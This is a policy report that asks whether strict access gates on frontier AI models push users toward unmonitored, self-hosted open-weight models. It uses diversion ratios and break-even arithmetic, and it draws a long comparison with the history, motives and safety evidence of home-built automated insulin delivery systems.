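# Do strict access gates on frontier AI push users to unmonitored tools? A comparison with home-built insulin systems

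## The question, the terms and what would count as substitution

AI companies and governments increasingly put the most capable AI systems behind checks. Users may have to prove who they are, live in the right country or explain what their work is for before a company will serve them. An access gate is any requirement that a person, an organisation or a product must meet before anyone may use or sell a capable AI system. Most gated systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

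This report examines whether strict access gates move users from monitored tools to unmonitored ones. If enough users move, a gate increases the harm its designers wanted to prevent.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, defends a qualified version of the claim that strict gates push users to unmonitored tools. In this version, restriction displaces risk when it comes "without governed alternatives". The idea is appealing partly because of a medical precedent, in which people with diabetes built their own automated insulin systems from open-source software that no regulator had authorised. But the claim is stated more confidently than the evidence on AI supports. Much of what Gomes cites concerns chip smuggling and the general growth of downloadable models. Smuggling shows that people evade hardware bans, but it doesn't show what an ordinary user does after a provider refuses them.

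### Hosted, open-weight and self-hosted models

A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, so the provider can record users' requests and the model's answers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), hosting lets the provider watch usage, limit its rate, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke a user's access and shut the model down.

An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers produced by training) anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. People often call such models "open source", but developers usually withhold the training code and data (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Once someone downloads a model, the developer can no longer apply any of the controls described above to that copy. Whoever holds the copy can also retrain it, remove its safety training and pass it on.

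Self-hosting means running an open-weight model on one's own machines, where its developer can't see how it is used. Many people instead use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can log and block use much as OpenAI can, so an open-weight model isn't necessarily unmonitored. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates this kind of managed hosting from local hosting, which it describes as hard or impossible to monitor.

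They also show that in early 2025, the graphics processors needed to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally cost at least $200,000, even at reduced precision, and those for DeepSeek v3 cost about $256,000. A small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. A company shut out by a gate may therefore be able to self-host something close to the frontier, while an individual usually has to settle for a much weaker model.

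### Four forms of gate

A regulator's approval of a product is a gate on the maker. The maker may not sell the product until the regulator approves it, and users do not have to apply for anything. Medical devices, including insulin systems, are regulated this way.

A government restriction on a model works differently because it can cut off a whole class of people from a product already on sale. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop offering its Mythos and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. Anthropic then suspended them for everyone, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. Having a good reason to use the models did not exempt anyone from the order.

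Providers vet users to identify those with a good reason for access. They check identity, location or purpose, and in the vetting programmes for cybersecurity and biology they then relax some restrictions for those who pass. Some people fail the checks, and others never apply, perhaps because they don't want to hand over their documents. Any count of those the gate excluded should include the people who never apply.

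Finally, a filter declines certain requests regardless of who makes them. In July 2026 the Reuters journalists Soni and Singh reported that Fable 5 routes cybersecurity questions to an older model and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has protections designed to block cyber work. Filters produce false refusals, where a legitimate request fails because it resembles a harmful one. But the user keeps the account, so a filter can divert a single task while the provider still sees the rest of the user's work, which is not possible with a nationality ban.

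Real gates combine these forms. Government restriction and user vetting overlapped soon after the Anthropic order, when OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge*.

### What people do when a gate stops them

Someone on the wrong side of a gate has roughly six options:

- wait for the rule to change or for an approved product to arrive
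- apply for access, where the gate has an application process
- use a weaker hosted model, which is what Fable 5's users get by default when they ask about cybersecurity
- change to another monitored provider, as Japan suggested it might do when it looked to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences after the June order
- self-host an open-weight model
- go without

Of these, only self-hosting reliably hides use from everyone else. A small hosting company may keep no useful logs. A foreign provider can read its users' requests, but a Western regulator may be unable to make it act on them. Gomes counts a move to providers outside Western regulation as a loss of oversight, and for a Western regulator it is one. Under the definition used here, however, use is monitored if some party able to act on misuse or harm can observe it, and a foreign provider may well meet that definition.

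Substitution occurs when a gate causes users to move from the gated tool to another tool. The diversion share is a narrower measure, the fraction of people turned away by a gate who move to an unmonitored tool. If Japan's agencies switch to OpenAI, that is substitution, but it does not add to the diversion share.

The idea comes from competition economics. The US Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms* defines the diversion ratio between two products as the fraction of the first product's lost sales that would go to the second after a change in terms, such as a price rise. The denominator matters because a thousand new self-hosters might be nearly everyone a gate excluded or a tiny fraction of them, and the policy conclusions would be quite different.

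### What would have happened anyway

Calling a move substitution requires comparing what people did with what they would have done without the gate. A rise in open-weight use alone does not show substitution, although press coverage often treats it as if it did.

Asharq Al-Awsat's story, whose headline attributes the surge to the US crackdown, reports figures from OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many different models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026. But the order against Anthropic only came in June, and Gordon reports that the four most-used models on the platform were already Chinese in the week of the order. The trend also began before 2026. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that open-weight models had grown to about a third of usage by late 2025, and that Chinese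 open-weight models had gone from as little as 1.2% in a week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. The figures also leave out self-hosting, which is what the claim is about, because requests sent through OpenRouter go to hosted copies.

Price explains much of the growth. In June 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens (fragments of text), compared with $50 for Fable 5. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared models' running costs and error rates on a hard science test. Open-weight models dominated at low and middle costs, while closed models were the most accurate. The performance gap has also been shrinking, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that some US firms shifted work to Chinese models to save money, but that use of closed models grew too, which is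 hard to reconcile with the idea that users are abandoning one kind of model for the other.

Other reasons have to do with control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions data that must stay on the premises and places without a reliable internet connection. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts, dated March 2023 to January 2025, and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models locally. One member complained that unannounced changes to a hosted service had broken their workflow. Another used models in therapy and had to protect patients' privacy. A third calculated that processing eight billion tokens cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 from the cheapest provider.

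Some members objected to "paternalistic" safety filters, which are a form of gate, so the forum contains some real substitution alongside a lot of adoption that would have happened anyway. The forum cannot be used to estimate the diversion share, because people who accepted a filter or gave up have little reason to post there. The same members also said that difficult installation, weaker performance and expensive hardware keep people away from local models.

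Anticipation complicates the test in the other direction. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to closed ones. A firm that switches to an open-weight model in March because it fears an order in June has responded to a gate, even though its switch appears in the data as part of the earlier trend. June is therefore a less clean dividing line than it first appears, and the comparison should be with a world that has neither the gate nor the expectation of one.

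An invented example shows how much the estimate of diversion depends on the comparison. Suppose 1,000 people leave a hosted service in the month it introduces an identity check, and the number of open-weight users in the same population rises by 300. A naive estimate is that the check diverted 30% of those who left. If the number of open-weight users was already rising by 200 a month, the check accounts for about 100 of the new users, or 10%. If 60 of those 100 went to a hosting company that monitors its customers, the share that moved to unmonitored tools is 4%.

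Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, make this reasoning precise. They compare no longer buying the original product to receiving the treatment in a medical trial. The outcome is whether people who stop buying it choose a particular substitute, and buying nothing also counts as a choice. The UK's competition authority collects similar evidence by asking shoppers where they would go if a store closed, and one could ask users of a hosted model the same question.

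Their other lesson is that there is no single diversion ratio. A small price rise drives away the customers least attached to a product, while a closure displaces all of them. In the car-market data they re-analysed, the estimate of how many customers would buy no car at all was around 30% lower when based on second choices than when based on small price changes. An identity check resembles the price rise and the June withdrawal resembles the closure, so a diversion share from one would be a poor guide to the other.

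### A break-even rule

How much diversion is too much? A simple rule helps, offered here as an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a provider can either serve a group under monitoring or shut it out. Let *m* be the expected harm per person under monitored access, *u* the expected harm per person among those who move to the unmonitored tool, and *d* the diversion share. Assume for now that everyone else goes without and does no harm with AI. For a group of *N* people, monitored access leads to harm of *N* × *m*, and shutting the group out leads to *N* × *d* × *u*. The gate lowers expected harm only if

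*d* × *u* < *m*

or, put another way, only if the diversion share is below *m*/*u*.

| Group and alternative tool | *m* | *u* | Break-even *d* | Assumed *d* | *d* × *u* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest, equally capable | 1 | 4 | 25% | 10% | 0.4 | falls by 60% |
| Mostly honest, equally capable | 1 | 4 | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | rises by 60% |
| Mostly honest, weaker | 1 | 2 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | falls by 20% |
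| Malicious, equally capable | 200 | 400 | 50% | 90% | 360 | rises by 80% |
| Malicious, weaker | 200 | 150 | none | 90% | 135 | falls by about a third |

For the mostly honest group, monitoring stops three-quarters of the harm, and the result depends on how many people move to the other tool. Monitoring stops only half of the harm from the malicious group, because its members hide their purposes. Nearly all of them will move if they can, so the result for this group depends on how good the other tool is. When *u* is below *m*, the gate lowers harm even if they all move.

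So the gap between closed and open-weight models matters a lot. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a July 2026 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. That lag makes a gate's advantage temporary for any fixed capability. The lag may also overstate the advantage while it lasts, since a weaker model with its safeguards removed can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses.

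Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on models where dedicated teams watch for them and block them. This is a judgement, and Saxe gives no usage data for it, but it is plausible for skilled groups. If it is right, a gate neither stops nor diverts those attackers, because they would not have used the hosted model anyway. The calculations for the malicious group then apply only to the careless or less skilled attackers who would have used it.

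Average harm can mislead when a group mixes harmless and dangerous people. Suppose 999 of 1,000 people are harmless and one is an attacker who would do 200 units of harm under monitoring and 400 outside it. Expected harm under monitored access is 0.2 per person. If a gate shuts everyone out and only 50 people (5%) divert, but the attacker is among them, harm doubles to 0.4 per person. Multiplying 5% by the average unmonitored harm across the whole group would have predicted a 90% fall. *u* therefore has to describe the people who actually move, and a low diversion share is not reassuring if it includes the most determined people.

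The assumption that everyone else goes without also favors the gate. If a share *e* of the group moves to another provider that monitors equally well, those people still cause *m* each, and the condition becomes *d* × *u* + *e* × *m* < *m*. In the table's first row, a gate with 10% diversion cut harm by 60%. If another 70% of the group moves to such a provider, harm rises by 10% instead. A single company's gate may therefore achieve very little even when hardly anyone self-hosts.

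This calculation leaves out the good that people would have done with the model, which is a separate loss and often the larger one for an honest group. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that in 2026 a coalition including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and respond to threats. If *b* is the benefit lost per person, the gate is worth having only when *m* − *d* × *u* is greater than *b*. In the table's first row, the gate prevents 0.6 units of harm per person. If access would have let the average member of that group prevent one unit of harm by fixing software flaws, shutting the group out does more harm than good at 10% diversion. Even if nobody diverted, the gate would only break even, because it would prevent one unit of harm and lose one unit of benefit.

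## Why people with diabetes built their own insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, because their immune system has attacked the cells that produce it. They have to take insulin for life, by injection or through a pump. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which over the years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, while too much can make blood sugar fall low enough to kill.

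Two devices make diabetes easier to manage. A continuous glucose monitor sends readings from a small sensor under the skin to a display in close to real time. An insulin pump delivers insulin through a thin tube at a rate the wearer programs. The wearer still has to make dozens of risky dosing decisions a day, as *Transformations in Diabetes Care* (2026) explains.

Automated insulin delivery uses software to connect the sensor and the pump. With each sensor reading, an algorithm estimates where glucose is heading, and the pump then gives more or less insulin. Diagnostics World News (2021) compares this to a programmable thermostat, but controlling insulin is harder because an injected dose can take 30 minutes to start working and may stay in the body for six hours or longer. The software therefore has to keep track of the insulin it has already given. If it used only the current reading,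 it would keep adding insulin before earlier doses had acted, and glucose would then crash.

Meals are the hardest part because food can raise glucose faster than insulin lowers it. Users of most systems therefore enter the carbohydrates they are about to eat and take a dose for them. These systems are called "hybrid" closed loops because the software handles the background insulin while the user handles meals.

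### From louder alarms to a working loop

Dana Lewis, an American with type 1 diabetes, used to sleep through her glucose monitor's alarms. In late 2013 someone shared code that could pull live readings off a monitor. Lewis and Scott Leibrand, now her husband, used the readings to build a system with louder alarms that also predicted her glucose and alerted her when to act, according to TuDiabetes' *Live interview with Dana Lewis, creator of Do-It-Yourself Pancreas System (#DIYPS)*. The system only gave advice, so Lewis still worked the pump herself.

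Parents couldn't see a child's readings from work or from another room. Nightscout, a free program, solved this by sending the readings to phones and watches. When Lewis and Leibrand launched their next project, OpenAPS, they reported that Nightscout had over 2,000 active users and the Facebook group around it had more than 10,000 members. The people who built and used these tools gathered under the hashtag #WeAreNotWaiting.

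To move from advice to automatic dosing, the system had to control a pump. Ben West, a programmer, had written open-source software that could communicate with Medtronic's pumps, and Lewis and Leibrand connected their system to it. In *Diabetes Data*, Lewis dates her first closed loop to December 2014. The OpenAPS launch statement gives autumn 2013, but that is probably the date of the earlier alarm system.

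OpenAPS followed in February 2015 as a free design that others could copy. The first version adjusted only background insulin, overnight and between meals. An early diaTribe report, *DiabetesMine's D-Data Exchange Features Do-It-Yourself Diabetes Technology*, counted 17 users worldwide. Developers later moved the OpenAPS algorithm to Android phones as AndroidAPS, while Loop, for iPhones, uses its own algorithm (Lal, Braune and colleagues, *Fully closed-loop systems*, 2026).

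The first hybrid closed loop to win approval anywhere was the MiniMed 670G, made by Medtronic (2016). Its dates fit between those of the DIY projects as follows:

| Date | DIY systems | Medtronic's 670G |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lewis and Leibrand close the loop | |
| February 2015 | OpenAPS launches | |
| June 2016 | OpenAPS has at least 40 users | Medtronic applies for US approval |
| September 2016 | | US regulator approves it |
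| November 2016 | "Looped" Facebook group starts | |
| Spring 2017 | | US sales begin |
| November 2018 | Looped has over 6,000 members | |
| May 2021 | Looped has over 22,000 members | |

Looped's founding date and 2021 membership come from Healio's *Loop artificial pancreas software safe, effective with community support* (2021). Not everyone in a Facebook group uses a home-built system, but the movement was clearly tiny when Medtronic applied for approval, and most of its growth came after the 670G went on sale in the United States. An American who joined Looped in 2018 may have been waiting for an insurer or a better product, but a first system had already been approved.

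### How long the regulator took, and how long the company took

According to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, the hashtag #WeAreNotWaiting referred to both slow device development and delays in regulatory approval. The usual account merges these complaints, although a faster regulator would fix only the approval delays.

Medtronic applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval of the 670G on 17 June 2016, and the agency approved it 103 days later, on 28 September, according to the approval letter (FDA, 2016). The FDA gave the application priority and didn't convene an advisory panel (FDA, *MiniMed 670G System*, 2016). When Lewis closed her loop, Medtronic was still 18 months away from filing. After approval, Medtronic took longer to start selling the device than the FDA had taken to review it.

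In its launch statement, OpenAPS described commercial systems as having been "in development for many years" and predicted that approval was still at least three years away. The FDA approved Medtronic's 670G about 19 months later. If the FDA had approved it on the day Medtronic filed, Americans would have gained a little over three months, so the review itself explains very little of the early DIY movement.

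Still, the approval requirement can add time before the review begins. A company has to run trials first and may design the product cautiously to get it approved, and that time is counted as development. Medtronic would presumably have tested a device that can kill its wearer even without a regulator, though perhaps for less time. The dates don't show how many of those years were due to the company and how many to the rules.

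The FDA also limited its approval of the 670G to people aged 14 and over and required a warning that it might be unsafe for children under seven. In 2017, a nine-year-old in the United States still had no approved hybrid closed loop.

Dexcom's Share is a better example of slow regulation than the 670G. Dexcom makes glucose monitors, and according to OpenAPS, the company had applied for approval of Share, its own remote-viewing product, before Nightscout became popular. Thousands of families were using Nightscout by the time Share was approved. OpenAPS also suggests that Nightscout sped up the approval, which may be true, but the claim comes from people with a stake in it.

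The review of Medtronic's later MiniMed 780G lasted at least 511 days, about five times as long as the 670G's. According to the FDA approval letter, the company filed in May 2021 and was still amending the application in October 2022. Some of that time may have been needed for the company to answer questions. Meanwhile, *Are all HCL systems the same?* (Santova, Plachy and colleagues, 2023) found 217 children in the Czech national register who had used the 780G for at least a year by the end of 2022. Czech patients could therefore get a system that American patients were still waiting for. But Americans had other approved systems by then, and the dates alone don't show that anyone turned to DIY while waiting for the 780G.

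### What users gave as their reasons

The most detailed evidence on motives comes from OPEN, a patient-led research project. Braune, Gajewska and colleagues (2021), in *Why #WeAreNotWaiting*, surveyed 897 people in 35 countries between November 2018 and March 2019. Of these, 722 were adults with diabetes and 175 were caregivers of children who used a DIY system. About 500 adults and 100 caregivers rated 14 statements about their motives for building a system, each on a five-point scale. The table gives the share who said that a statement fully or largely applied to them.

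| Reason for building a system | Adults | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| Better overall glucose control | 93.5% | 95% |
| Less frequent interaction with diabetes technology | 81.1% | 86% |
| No commercial system available in their country | 70.8% | 80% |
| Treatment goals not met with the available options | 68.4% | 69% |
| Commercial systems did not suit individual needs | 63.5% | 47% |
| Out-of-pocket cost of commercial systems | 33.5% | 31% |
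| Lack of adequate medical support | 21.0% | 30% |

The most popular answers are reasons to want any kind of automation, and a satisfied buyer of the 670G would probably have chosen them too. The answers about commercial systems better explain why people chose DIY over an approved product, and the most common of these was availability.

But "not available" could mean that a regulator hadn't approved a system, that the company hadn't launched it or that nobody would pay for it. None of the 14 statements mentioned regulators. The FDA also didn't regulate what most respondents could buy, since 77% lived in Europe and only 11% in the United States. Even in February 2020, when data collection began for *Retrospective Comparison of Commercially Available Automated Insulin Delivery* (Schütz, Rami-Merhar and colleagues, 2024), the 670G was the only commercial system to have reached the Austrian market.

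An approved system can still be hard to get. One Australian parent wrote that the 670G had become available there within the previous fortnight, but that no one could get the training or the sensors. The family had been using a DIY loop for nearly three years and blamed "business based decisions" for the wait.

The respondents were self-selected. Researchers recruited them through Looped, a Facebook group for AndroidAPS users, and the movement's hashtags, and offered the survey only in English and German. More than four in five had a university degree, and about a quarter worked in information technology. The researchers included Lewis and a member of the AndroidAPS project. Braune and colleagues acknowledge that this closeness to the community may have biased the work.

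A bigger problem for the question of substitution is that the sample includes only people who had built a system, and leaves out those who waited, bought a commercial product or never heard of DIY. The 70.8% is therefore the share of builders who lacked an approved option, and it can't be used to work out how many people without an approved option became builders. A later OPEN survey did include people who had not built a system. *Psychosocial Outcomes Among Users and Nonusers of Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* compares 451 users with 141 non-users from 47 countries and finds that the users were more often men and had higher incomes. But the non-users had volunteered for a survey about DIY systems, so they can't represent everyone who went without one.

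Only a small share of people with type 1 diabetes turned to home-built systems. *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact*, a 2025 study of 383 users' written accounts, puts the number of users worldwide at more than 10,000, while millions of people have type 1 diabetes. Many of them have neither a pump nor a sensor and so could not have built a system, but the share would be low even among those who could. The study also reports that users sometimes struggled to get the parts and set the systems up.

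### Locked data, price and missing features

People built the first projects, Lewis's alarm and Nightscout, because manufacturers kept readings on their own devices. Neither tool dosed insulin. In Quantified Self's *Do It Yourself Diabetes*, Lewis defended the "hacking" of monitors and pumps as a way of sharing data. It is less clear that locked devices caused the dosing systems. Open devices would have removed one grievance but also made a loop much easier to build, so DIY use might well have been higher.

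Only a third of respondents to the OPEN survey cited the cost of commercial systems as a reason for building their own. The DIY software is free, but it needs a pump and a sensor, which are expensive where no insurer or health service pays for them. In the same survey, 82% reported out-of-pocket expenses, averaging $530 a year. So people who couldn't afford a commercial system often couldn't afford a DIY one either, and any survey of DIY users would miss them.

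Cost matters more for people who already have the hardware but can't get an approved system reimbursed. One respondent doubted that they would meet their health insurer's criteria for the 670G. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, a 2023 review, gives lower cost and customisation as the two reasons why DIY systems still appealed once commercial ones were on sale.

The evidence on features is stronger, because some of it comes from people who had used an approved system and left it. medwireNews describes a study by John Lum and colleagues of 558 people who had just started using Loop. Most had used an automated system before, predominantly Medtronic's commercial one, so a lack of approved systems can't be why they switched. The participants were mostly well-educated and affluent, so they may not be typical.

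Some OPEN respondents wanted to set their own glucose target, which the commercial systems of the time didn't allow, or to give a dose from a smartwatch. Parents wanted to monitor and adjust a child's system remotely. One person who had used the 670G for more than a year "felt helpless" because they couldn't influence its algorithm.

Regulation may also be partly to blame for the rigidity of commercial systems. One respondent complained that their fixed target had more to do with legal liability than with patients' needs. *Prevalence, Safety, and Metabolic Control Among Danish Children and Adolescents* (Fagerberg, Borch and colleagues, 2024) also attributes the narrower range of settings to liability. If this is right, the regulatory gate pushed some users away by making the approved product more rigid, and faster FDA approval would not have changed that. These studies did not measure how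 much of the rigidity came from regulators, from lawyers or from a wish to keep the product simple.

### What happened once approved systems were widely available

DIY use did not collapse when the shortage of approved systems ended, which suggests that the shortage was not its only cause. It is hard to say whether use grew or shrank, because the worldwide counts measure different things. Braune and colleagues cite an estimate of 1,500 users in 2018. Lum's group wrote that at least 9,000 people had used Loop, including people who had stopped. A form on the OpenAPS website had recorded 3,262 users by March 2024.

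*Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (2026) states that worldwide adoption has "steadily increased" since 2015 and gives the number from the OpenAPS form. That number is weak evidence of a steady increase, since people who stop using a DIY system have little reason to report it.

National data are better, though they cover single years. Fagerberg and colleagues asked every children's diabetes clinic in Denmark how many of its patients used a DIY system in spring 2022, and the clinics reported 56 out of 2,950, or 1.9%. The Czech study by Santova and colleagues analysed 512 closed-loop users, of whom 84 children (16%) were on AndroidAPS. The national register held 4,427 children, so at least 1.9% of them were on AndroidAPS. The true figure is probably higher, because the study left out anyone who had used their system for less than a year.

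Denmark gives commercial systems free to most children with type 1 diabetes, which largely removes price as a reason for choosing DIY. The 31 children who joined the Danish study had used their DIY systems for 2.4 years on average, and only one had used a commercial system before. Most had therefore started around 2019 or 2020, when far fewer commercial systems were available, and kept using DIY as more appeared. People who turn to an unapproved tool during a shortage may keep it after the shortage ends, particularly if it works and they have spent months learning to run it.

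Commercial systems spread much faster than DIY systems ever had. In England, Wales and Jersey, the share of children with type 1 diabetes on a hybrid closed loop rose from 15% in 2022/23 to 36% in 2023/24 (National Paediatric Diabetes Audit, 2025) and 62% in 2024/25 (National Paediatric Diabetes Audit, *NPDA 2024/25 results at a glance*, 2026). These totals don't separate approved loops from DIY ones, but DIY use on the Danish or Czech scale could account for very little of the rise.

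DIY's share of all closed-loop use has therefore almost certainly fallen, even if the number of DIY users has not. If 2% of the children in the British audit had used a DIY system throughout, they would have made up 13% of closed-loop users in 2022/23 and 3% two years later, without any of them switching. The new approved systems mostly went to people who had never used a closed-loop system.

In at least one place, DIY use became part of ordinary care. Since 2020, BC Diabetes, a public clinic in Canada, has offered eligible patients Loop, AndroidAPS and a related app for free, with clinical support. *Improved Glycemia and Quality of Life With Open-Source AID* draws on 1,840 patient-years of use there up to April 2025, equivalent to about 350 people using the systems throughout. Clinicians could monitor how patients were doing, although no regulator had authorised the software.

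The supply of compatible hardware may eventually determine whether people keep building their own systems. Every Danish child whose family answered the survey used one of two older Omnipod pumps, the Eros or the Dash. The manufacturer discontinued the Eros at the end of 2023, about a year after launching a pump with built-in automated delivery, according to T1D Exchange's *T1D registry technology trends 2025* (2025). Fagerberg and colleagues had warned that this could happen because companies with their own automated systems have little incentive to keep selling pumps that work with someone else's software. A fall in DIY use after 2023 might therefore mean only that people could no longer get compatible pumps.

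People who still use home-built systems have a reason that didn't exist in 2014. Some now run them without entering meals, relying on the software to detect and respond to the rise in glucose. Several manufacturers are testing this, but as of January 2026 no regulator had cleared a commercial system for it, according to Lal and colleagues. The researchers compare the situation to the years when DIY was the only way to get a closed loop outside a clinical trial. Most of them belong to or work closely with the open-source community, so they may overrate how many people want the feature. But for someone who forgets to enter meals, it could matter more than anything the approved products offer.

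## How safe the home-built insulin systems were and how regulators responded

Researchers judge an insulin system mainly by time in range and severe hypoglycaemia. Time in range is the share of the day that a person's glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L), and international guidelines set a target of more than 70%. Severe hypoglycaemia is glucose so low that the person needs someone else's help because they are confused, unconscious or having a seizure. Researchers need both measures because a system can reduce high glucose by giving more insulin, which makes dangerous lows more likely. They also count cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can occur when a pump stops delivering insulin.

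### The CREATE trial

The best evidence comes from CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). Burnside, Lewis and colleagues assigned 44 people to a version of AndroidAPS and 53 to a pump and sensor without automation. About half the participants were children. Over 24 weeks, average time in the target glucose range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with AndroidAPS and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis.

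By the end, 60% of the AndroidAPS group met the 70% target, against 15% of the others, according to the American Diabetes Association's *New Study Shows Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery* (2022). *Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery* (Halperin, Chambers and colleagues, 2023), a position statement for the charity Diabetes Canada, reports that 52% met the target while also spending less than 4% of the time below range, against 11% of the others. So most of those who reached the target didn't do it by letting their glucose run low. Episodes of very high glucose with ketones were slightly more frequent with AndroidAPS, at rates that work out to roughly seven episodes against six.

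CREATE is much better evidence on glucose control than on rare harms. Forty-four people over 24 weeks add up to about 20 person-years, and zero severe lows in that time is compatible with a true rate as high as 15 per 100 person-years. The participants had a preproduction pump, a single version of the software and support from a research team, while people at home may use old pumps and change the code. Because the other group had no automation, the trial couldn't show whether a home-built loop was as safe as an approved one. Dana Lewis of OpenAPS was one of the investigators.

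Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, discuss a second randomised trial, in which 20 adults used AndroidAPS for four weeks. Their glucose control was similar to that of people using commercial systems. The trial raised no safety concerns, but four weeks is too short to say much about safety. De Bock had also led CREATE, so this is not an independent assessment.

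### People who set up Loop by themselves

Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021) studied conditions closer to ordinary use in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*. They followed 558 Americans aged 1 to 71 who had started Loop on their own or with instructions from the community, and gave them no guidance on how to run it. Over six months, average time in range rose from 67% to 73%, and HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the previous few months, fell from 6.8% to 6.5%. There were no confirmed cases of ketoacidosis.

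Thirty-five participants had 51 severe lows between them, a rate of 18.7 per 100 person-years. In the three months before they started Loop, the group's rate had been 181. The recorded rate fell by about 90%, but Lum and colleagues caution that they collected the two figures differently. Participants gave the earlier number from memory. For the later number, the researchers reviewed each report and counted it only if the description met their definition. Some people may also have started Loop after an unusually bad few months, in which case they would have improved somewhat anyway.

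The rate of 18.7 is higher than the rates in studies of other closed-loop systems. Lum and colleagues suggest that their weekly text prompts caught more events, that participants lacked the close supervision of a clinical trial, or that participants were at higher risk to begin with. They attribute only one of the 51 events to Loop.

The participants were unusually well off and already had good glucose control. Of those who gave their household income, 70% reported at least $100,000 a year. Only 53 of the 547 participants (10%) had used an automated system before, 37 of them Medtronic's 670G, so very few of these new users had tried an approved system and left it. medwireNews reported that most participants had used an automated system before, which doesn't match the paper.

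### Home-built and approved systems compared

Three observational studies compare open-source systems with commercial ones. The earliest, from the UK, compared 30 DIY users with 38 people on the 670G, the first commercial system. *A scoping review* reports that, in the six-month results, the DIY users' glucose was in range 78.5% of the time and the 670G users' 68.2%. Later commercial systems have improved on the 670G, though.

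Zekai Wu led a Canadian study of 78 adults and summarised it in Type 1 Better's *Are open-source or commercial automated insulin delivery systems better*. Open-source users spent an hour and 43 minutes more per day in the target glucose range than commercial users and had slightly more lows. Neither group had a severe low or ketoacidosis. Wu concludes from this that open-source systems are "just as safe" in real life, but 78 people are far too few to establish that.

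The most recent comparison, *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, covers 198 young people in British Columbia. The BC Diabetes clinic had built open-source systems for 143 of them, and the other 55 used Tandem's commercial system. Time in range did not differ significantly between the groups over 18 months. One person in each group lost consciousness from severe low blood sugar. The researchers, some of whom work at the clinic, call the open-source systems "non-inferior", but they set no margin in their methods for how much worse a system could be and still qualify. By 18 months they had HbA1c results for only 14 of the 143 open-source users.

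Home-built loops probably control their typical users' glucose about as well as approved ones would. The evidence on serious harm is weaker, because none of these studies is large enough to detect a modest difference in rare events.

### Harm that the studies could miss

The rate of severe low blood sugar that researchers find depends heavily on how they look for it. *Improved Glycemia and Quality of Life With Open-Source AID* reports no deaths, four episodes of ketoacidosis and 14 severe lows over 1,840 patient-years, based on BC Diabetes's pooled records of 1,442 patients on open-source systems.

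| Group | How researchers counted severe lows | Events | Rate per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lum's participants, three months before Loop | Participants recalled them | 247 | 181 |
| Lum's participants, six months on Loop | Weekly prompts, then a check of each report | 51 | 18.7 |
| BC Diabetes patients | Patients reported them to the clinic | 14 | 0.8 |
| CREATE, AndroidAPS group | Trial follow-up | 0 | 0 |

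The rate among Lum's Loop users was about 25 times the rate at BC Diabetes, although most of the clinic's patients also used Loop. Clinical support may explain part of the gap, and the clinic's patients may have been at lower risk. But it's hard to believe that Loop is 25 times safer in Vancouver, and events that patients never mentioned probably explain a good part of the difference.

Lum's count could also be too low. Of 799 people who enrolled, the researchers excluded 241, nearly all because they had sent too little data or none. The analysis required at least 14 days of sensor readings, so someone who had a frightening episode of low blood sugar in the first week and went back to an ordinary pump could be missing from it. Another 62 people stopped sending Loop data without explanation.

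Most DIY users have been well educated and good with computers, and less skilled people might do worse, but the evidence is mixed. CREATE recruited many people with little or no experience of automated delivery. Halperin and colleagues cite interviews with clinicians who had spent six months supporting patients on a commercial loop. Patients who were confident with technology tended to interfere with the system too much, while some of those the clinicians had expected to struggle did better by leaving it alone. Skill may matter more for building and repairing a loop than for using one, and a trial or clinic that installs the software doesn't test whether patients can build a loop themselves.

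### The 2019 overdose and the FDA's warning

In May 2019 the FDA warned patients and clinicians against using unauthorised diabetes devices, after receiving a report that a home-built system had given a patient an insulin overdose that needed medical treatment. The patient survived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019).

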